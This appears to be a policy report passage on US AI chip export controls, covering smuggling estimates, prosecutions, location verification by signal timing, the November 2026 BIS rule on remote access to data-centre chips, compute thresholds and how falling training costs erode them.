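The diversion figure depends heavily on two cases that no court has tested, which together account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. One involves the server maker Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly had about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips in its data centres than it had imported. The researchers also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. They chose about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thought the true share could be as low as 10% or well over half.

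An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are reasonably close, but they support each other less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale model borrowed the CNAS assumptions about sellers.

Customs data offer a more independent check. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one Asian country in 2024 and 2025, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap might have an innocent explanation, because customs agencies can value or classify the same goods differently. But if it consists of smuggled servers priced about the same as those in the Supermicro case, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips from one route. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also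 found evidence of diverted chips in public records and said its tally almost certainly understated the problem.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that smuggling matters, even though the total is very uncertain. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range exceeds the computing power of all the H20s China imported before the 2025 restrictions, which Epoch puts at 220,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling also seems to respond to policy. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20.

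Prices give some idea of how much the controls hinder buyers. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can reach 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A well-funded company could afford even the higher price, though finding tens of thousands of chips for one large training run might be harder than paying for them.

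### Prosecutions and the people who enforce the rules

The largest US case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro. They allege that the defendants helped sell $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the defendants also allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.

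In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) counted eleven defendants and two guilty pleas in four cases since November 2025. The $974 million total appears to include only $510 million from the Supermicro case. In each of the four cases, someone bought the chips legally from a US supplier and an intermediary later diverted them.

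Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. By then, US officials had reportedly found gaps in the company's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

BIS has few people to pursue these cases. In 2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In May 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. It spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024, less than the estimated profits from three smuggling operations that year. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the whole agency in 2027, up from $191 million in 2025. In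 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a July 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar thinks even that would leave BIS short of resources.

Grunewald and Fist suggest paying insiders for information. A Senate bill from April 2025 would copy a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties they help to collect. This could work well against chip smuggling because a salesperson or warehouse worker may notice a fake customer long before an officer in another country does.

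### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Location verification could check far more chips than inspectors can visit. The most promising method relies on landmark servers, which are computers at known locations outside China. A landmark server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare it in advance because the number is new each time.

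The server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. Signals travel about 50% faster through air, so a cautious verifier who could not rule out a radio link would use 1,500 km instead.

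Indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own calculations all add time, so most chips are much closer to the server than the maximum distance implied by their reply time. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but a chip that replies slowly may be near or far.

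A circle with a radius of 1,000 km may include several countries. Verifiers can narrow down the location by using servers closer to the data centre, or several servers whose circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the method can be this accurate only if network delays are very small. Near a border, the check may not show which country a chip is in.

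Even an accurate location does not show who is using the chip or why. A Chinese company could be renting it over the internet from a permitted data centre. The check also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who copied it could answer for a chip that was somewhere else. The check cannot find a chip that is in a crate or switched off, which Avellar notes is a weakness during shipping and storage.

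Chips that stop responding can still provide useful evidence. One unresponsive chip may be broken, but if a thousand from the same order stop responding in the same week, BIS has good reason to investigate and can use the sales records to find out who bought them. Avellar recommends using timing checks first, then a video inspection or a visit if something looks wrong. A video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially with AI.

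### Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers install themselves. According to TechRound, it uses security features already in Nvidia's chips. It estimates a chip's location from signal delays and data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

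On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Bloomberg's reporters saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

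The requirement addresses one known route, in which a foreign cloud company imports chips and passes some of them on. It would do less to stop a front company that does not present itself as a cloud provider. When the requirement was announced, the tool covered just over 100,000 chips, probably no more than a few per cent of the world's stock. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of chip tracking. The original bill, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on restricted chips. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year and allows more choice of method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits at the customer's site could satisfy it without any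 signal from the chip. She argues that these audits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because smugglers could otherwise prepare for them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives privately telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, its decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least a basic version of tracking is feasible.

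As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, but lawmakers planned to attach it to the annual defence bill too. Faisal reports that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the act's effect would depend largely on which one the department chose.

### Registries and limits built into chips

A location check is more useful if BIS knows who is supposed to have the chip. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS keep a registry of restricted chips. Anyone who transferred more than 100 of them to a foreign owner or location would have to report the transfer within a month. They think BIS could do this under its existing powers, at little cost to large sellers, which probably track most of this information already.

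A smuggler could lie to the registry, but BIS could check the false entry against a location test or an inspection. Failing to report would itself be an offence, which might be easier to prove than a plan to supply China. The threshold of 100 chips spares small businesses some paperwork, but it is a weakness. Many of the sellers that journalists found in China handled only dozens of chips a month, and buyers could combine small orders into a large cluster.

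Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. Under one design, a chip would need a new digital licence every few months and would slow down or stop without one, so a smuggled chip would gradually become useless. Sastry and colleagues discuss another design, which would restrict how fast chips can exchange data. A customer could still run small jobs but would struggle to connect enough chips to train a leading model.

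These limits would restrict a chip even after it had reached the wrong owner, which location verification cannot do. They would also be much riskier, because a fault in the licensing system, or a hostile government or criminal who took control of it, could shut down a hospital's computers. Secure versions would probably need new hardware, so they would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

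### Cost, security and foreign trust

Cost is a weak objection to location verification. IAPS estimated that the necessary software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million, according to Transformer. IAPS also estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of at most $12.5 million a year. In one 2024 case, a Chinese buyer ordered 2,400 smuggled H100s for $120 million; at that price, $12.5 million would buy about 250. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests that a system might not need many new ones.

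Critics also called the bill's original six-month deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters replied that the H100 already contained the necessary key and needed only new software, which IAPS thought might take as little as six months to deploy. The committee's version of the bill extends the deadline to a year, so this dispute now matters less.

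The privacy objection depends on how much data a tool collects. A timing check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. Fleet Intelligence can also monitor power use and how busy each chip is, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. A competitor or government with this data might be able to tell when a company was training a large model. A law could reduce this risk by requiring only location data.

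Nvidia has argued against putting "kill switches" and secret access points in chips because attackers might find and use them. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips already contain such features, which the company denies. Nvidia is right about the danger, but a timing check needs neither feature. New software can contain mistakes, though, so independent experts should test it before a government makes it compulsory. Nvidia's objection is much stronger against chips that need a licence to keep working, because the licence requirement is itself a kill switch.

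Lost trust is the hardest drawback of tracking to estimate. Foreign governments may not want chips that send information to an American company or agency, and some might buy from Huawei instead. Huawei has few chips to spare for now, so the United States could probably introduce tracking without losing many customers. That will become harder if Chinese production catches up.

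## Data centres and rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent one in another country. Its engineers send their software and data over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, train the model on the chips there, and download the finished weights. Export lawyers call this remote access. No chip crosses the Chinese border, so customs officers have nothing to intercept, and location verification would correctly show every chip in its permitted place.

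For years US law allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips through the cloud. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power this way was not subject to its export rules, and it took the same view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes the BIS guidance confirming this. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy H100s, but it could rent them from another company in Malaysia.

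By February 2026, Tang and Tran were calling the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls were meant to stop. BIS had started to respond. Its licences for H200 sales to China required buyers to disclose who would use the chips remotely.

### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to rented chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public had commented on it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

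Under the main provision, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. US export law treats awareness that something is very likely as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

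"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP (the measure of chip power that BIS uses in its other AI chip rules) in a single data centre or across several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Two buildings that each supply 400 H100s to a Chinese company would exceed the limit if the operator ran them as one system, but not if they were separate.

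The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre starts supplying that much compute to a Chinese-owned customer years later, the centre's owner or operator needs a licence, even if a previous owner bought the chips. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign server, because the usual allowance for products with little American content does not apply.

Data centres that were already providing such services have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, so some of these services may continue.

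A separate provision covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, they do not need one if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and monthly reports are filed.

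The following examples show how the two provisions combine.

| Data centre | Who uses the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| German-owned, in Germany | Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s | Yes, because 15.8 million TPP exceeds the threshold |
| German-owned, in Germany | The same subsidiary rents 500 H100s | No, because 7.9 million TPP is below it |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian hospitals | Yes, because of the destination |
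| American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian hospitals | No, but monthly reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s | Yes, because the American exemption covers only the destination rule |

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, from the limit on remote access. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business. However, many of the chips that run a recommender could also train a language model, so the data centre's operator has to know both who its customers are and what they are doing.

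The rule seems not to cover foreign customers' use of chips in American data centres, because it applies when someone exports chips or changes their use abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by the time Tang and Tran wrote, would state explicitly that export law can cover foreigners' use of American cloud services.

### How big is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out as:

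12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the whole cluster draws:

760 × 1.4 kW ≈ 1,060 kW, or roughly 1 megawatt

That is about as much electricity as 850 American homes use on average. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the cluster would have 95 servers, which fit in one large room. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would reach the same threshold.

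A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts and be very hard to hide. It would need a high-voltage connection, usually its own substation, and rows of cooling units that satellites can photograph. The grid operator would have to plan for the extra demand long before the site opened. Local officials would see building plans and often applications for backup generators, which need air-quality permits in many places. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and permits to estimate the capacity of the largest data centres. A 2025 Texas law created special connection rules for new customers that need 75 megawatts or more.

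A 1-megawatt site would not stand out by its electricity use. A small factory or a hospital can use that much, and the electricity company has no reason to ask what the machines are computing. A site of 10 or 20 megawatts is easier to recognise as a data centre, but it could be mistaken for one of the thousands that store files and run websites.

Even a perfect map of the world's data centres would leave the new rule hard to enforce, because the threshold counts the computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese-owned companies, regardless of its total size. A customer could exceed the threshold with less than 1% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site. Satellite images would show the site, but only the operator's records could show who was renting those chips.

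### Local limits on data centres

Towns and regions also restrict data centres, but usually to protect residents from higher electricity bills, water shortages, noise or the loss of land. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data-centre project after residents objected to its use of water and power. A council concerned about water has no reason to treat a data centre that trains AI differently from one that stores photographs, and it may welcome either if the developer installs a cooling system that uses less water.

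Local limits on data centres can still slow AI development if enough places adopt them, but builders can often go elsewhere. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres in 2019 because it was short of land and power. Many developers built in the nearby Malaysian state of Johor instead, which helped to create the industry that BIS now wants to control. Local permits are more useful to an AI regulator as a source of information, since planning officers learn about a large site before it opens.

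### Checks on cloud customers

A data centre operator is better placed than a chip exporter to supervise customers. An exporter may lose track of a chip after selling it, while a cloud company deals with its customers every day. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can reduce or cut off access immediately. Cutting off access doesn't require finding chips in a warehouse in another country and recovering them.

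A cloud company's know-your-customer check would include asking who is paying and whether the planned work fits the customer's business. For example, a three-person company that wants 1,000 H100s for six months should have a convincing explanation. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The November rule has a similar effect less directly, because a data centre operator must investigate who owns its customers to find out whether it needs a licence.

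These checks should be strictest for the largest customers. Members of Tang and Tran's working group discussed a tiered system that would reserve the closest scrutiny for the most powerful chips and leave routine work largely alone. They thought this would be "quite doable" for data centres abroad, where BIS can attach conditions to chip exports, but legally harder for data centres in the United States.

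BIS can also approve data centres in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described a scheme under which a vetted foreign data centre can receive chips without a separate licence for every shipment, provided the host government assures the United States that the technology will be safe. This rewards honest operators for keeping good records, while an ordinary licence requirement mainly adds to their paperwork.

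### Reporting, registration and inspection

A government could instead ask about the work. The size of a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

At 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, 760 H100s would carry out 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

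The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report any single-site cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting costs little for a company that can afford such a large run, but it relies on the developer, who can undercount operations or not report at all. A second report from the cloud company would make lying riskier, but many large developers own some of their data centres and so don't always need a cloud company.

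Data centres would have to register whether or not anyone was training a large model in them. The EU already has a similar requirement for environmental reasons. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database each year, so a site with 760 H100s would have to register. The database covers energy, water and waste heat rather than chips and customers, but it suggests that registering 1-megawatt sites is administratively possible.

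Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they did not know who in the country had bought AI chips. He asked the United States for a list of importers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, he had said that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

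Inspectors could check a data centre's entry in a register by counting its chips and comparing its electricity bills with the operator's account of how busy the chips were. High electricity use would suggest that servers reported as idle were in fact running. But to learn what the servers were doing, inspectors would have to examine customers' confidential software or the logs of what those customers ran.

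### Treaties that cap or register clusters

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits that would apply to every country, including the United States. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where monitors could check how it was used.

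The 16-chip limit makes more sense alongside the training limits, because someone with a legal undeclared cluster would struggle to break the ban. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. As intended, the treaty would therefore stop companies from training new models anywhere near today's frontier.

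The table compares thresholds in the draft treaty and elsewhere. It includes an allowance from the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced and has formally withdrawn. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the allowance would have let many buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a licence exception.

| Threshold | Size in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
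|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty, declared clusters | 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | 500 years |
| November 2026 rule | 760 | 1 MW | 38 days | 10 years |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance per buyer | 1,700 | 2.4 MW | 17 days | 5 years |
| Biden order, reportable clusters | 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 1 month |

A cluster of 16 H100s fits in one or two racks and uses about as much electricity as a public charging point for an electric car. No satellite or grid operator would notice it, so monitors would have to trace chips from the factory onwards and rely on informants and inspections to find any they missed. If 1% of the world's stock of chips at the start of 2026 escaped registration, it would be enough for more than 9,000 such clusters. Most of these would do no harm on their own, but a government that feared cheating would worry about someone combining them.

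A higher limit would be easier to verify, since satellites can help find 100-megawatt sites, but it would allow much larger training runs. A treaty also needs its most powerful members to accept inspections of their own companies and perhaps military sites. Export controls avoid that problem because the United States can impose them alone.

### How companies might get around the rule

The easiest way to evade the rules in 2026 is probably through a shell customer, a company with no visible connection to China that rents chips and lets a Chinese company use them. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China had already reached cloud services through intermediaries that hid their identity. Companies also use intermediaries in ordinary business. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to The Business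 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The parent-company test helps only if the data centre can identify the real parent, which is difficult when a nominee owns the shares or the true user is named only in a private contract.

Customers could also spread their work across several unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at each. This is practical for running a finished model, because each answer is a separate job and the copies of the model do not need to communicate. It also suits experiments that use a few hundred chips each. A single large training run is harder to divide, although some members of Tang and Tran's group thought regulators should plan for that possibility. They suggested that if someone could split a run across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be about ten times lower. For the November rule, that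 would mean about 76 H100s.

A much lower compute threshold would cover many more university groups and start-ups. Cloud companies would also have to compare payment details and patterns of use, perhaps with their competitors, to spot a customer using several accounts. Tang and Tran warn that most people facing this extra scrutiny would be lawful users. Some members of their working group replied that a well-chosen threshold could still exclude ordinary research, which uses far less compute than frontier models do.

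Training across many sites is established practice for companies that own the sites and the fast connections between them. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, so the rule's provision on linked data centres is sensible. Training over the ordinary internet is less advanced. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using machines on three continents, but the run took only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ run. Methods have improved since then, and training a medium-sized model this way is now realistic. A secret run at the frontier would still need many providers to supply thousands of chips reliably for months without any of them becoming suspicious.

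If cloud rules tighten, some companies may go back to buying chips, and Tang and Tran expect the pressure for smuggling to increase. Conversely, a Chinese company that can legally buy enough H200s has less need to rent. BIS therefore has to set its rules for sales and rentals together, or buyers will use whichever route has the looser rules.

### Objections from industry and host countries

Data-centre companies object that the rule punishes them for decisions that were legal when they made them. They could rely on BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014, and some built sites and signed long contracts for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. A company that runs many sites may have to separate its Chinese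 customers' work from everyone else's, which could leave some chips idle.

The way the administration wrote the rule may have made it harder for companies to understand. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and warns that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk. Lenders had become nervous before the rule appeared. On November 13, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with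 S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers estimated about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped.

The Malaysian government has cooperated up to a point. It told operators to comply and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies while rejecting limits on investors from other countries. The United States has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Those threats give Malaysia a strong reason to help, but also a reason to buy chips from other suppliers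 when it can.

The damage to the industry may be smaller if other customers take the space. Data centres in Asia have begun approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand. The Business Times reported in November that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 had fallen from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. This 7% fall is modest, and the rule may not be the only cause.

### Early signs of the effect on Chinese developers

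Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, normally puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. If that is right, Moonshot has relied on remote access for much of its computing power, and ending that access would matter more than many of the controls on machines and chips have.

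That forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule still allows rentals below the threshold, and BIS can license larger ones. Moonshot may also find intermediaries or Chinese chips. The sources were anonymous, and the rule was only a week old.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of the sources attributed this partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could delay the launch further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

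## How cheaper and more efficient AI weakens hardware limits

Limits on chips, clusters and training runs restrict computing power, but governments worry about what models can do. The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a limit that rules out a dangerous model this year may allow an equally dangerous one in two years, even if everybody obeys the limit.

### From money to capability

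Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer spends money on operations, then uses the operations to produce a model that performs at some measurable level, such as its accuracy in predicting text:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the number of operations a given amount of money buys, and f_a is the performance a developer can get from those operations. Both improve over time. Performance differs from capability, which is what real problems a model can solve. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, while a capability such as writing working software can appear suddenly. A regulator who sets a threshold in operations is therefore guessing where a dangerous capability will appear, and the guess goes out of date as developers get more performance from the same number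 of operations.

For specialised models, a compute threshold may be too high from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the number for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which would monitor training from 10²² operations upwards, would miss a model that small.

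### Better algorithms, cheaper hardware and distillation

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability by improving model designs, training methods and the choice of data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute helps when the algorithms stay the same, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms.

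That estimate is very uncertain. The estimated benefit of compute differed across the three Llama families, and the full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold.

Hardware improves more slowly, with operations per dollar growing about 1.3-fold each year, according to the same work on verification. This lets more people afford a run of a given size, but it does not weaken a limit written in operations, because 10²⁶ operations are the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. If algorithms improve sixfold and hardware 1.3-fold each year, the cost of training to a fixed capability falls nearly eightfold a year, so a $100 million model would cost about $1.6 million after two years. Export controls can at least slow the hardware gains in China, whose factories still make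 few AI chips.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from someone else's training. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained a much smaller model on R1's answers. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead.

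A compute threshold normally counts the operations used to train a distilled model but not those used to train the original. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for a similar reason, so distillation can lower a follower's costs by more than the sixfold figure. Customs officers can't stop distillation. The company that runs the stronger model can find and block suspicious accounts, which reportedly contributed to Z.AI's delays, but nobody can block access to a model whose weights are already public.

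### How fast a threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor r each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ rᵗ

At the central estimate of a sixfold reduction each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The table also shows the older estimate and a ninefold rate, which Ho and colleagues found when they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

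| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |

These figures suggest that the November 2026 rule on remote access will weaken quickly. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes more than ten years on about 760 H100s, the rule's limit. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a Chinese company could train an equally capable model on those chips in about 21 months starting a year from now, or in three and a half months starting in two years.

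To keep up, BIS would have to divide the limit by six every year. A limit equivalent to 760 H100s would fall to about 127 after one year and 21 after two, or about three ordinary servers. To address the cause, MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

Small developers may benefit less than the formula implies. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, so improvements reach others through leaks, rediscovery and employees who change jobs. Some methods also work best in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves about 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this and assumed the same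 rate at every scale.

### Why prices fall faster than training compute

Epoch AI's estimate that AI gets 13 times cheaper each year measures something different from the sixfold figure. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 40 cents per thousand.

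The 13-fold figure measures the price of using a finished model, while the sixfold figure measures the operations needed to train one. Prices fall partly because algorithms improve, but also because chips get cheaper, companies distil large models into small ones and competition cuts profits. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance fell 66% a quarter when that level was new, but 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra until competitors catch up.

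Training compute and prices can move in opposite directions. A developer may train a small model for much longer than usual because it will be cheap to run afterwards. This increases the number of training operations but lowers the price of each answer. Replacing 6 with 13 in the formula above would therefore be a mistake.

Falling prices matter when a government hopes to keep a capability away from people without powerful chips. Such a limit won't work for long, because small models soon catch up with large ones. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

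### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Compute thresholds can become outdated as AI becomes more efficient. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is below the threshold in California's AI safety law, SB 53, which is the same one President Biden's reporting order used.

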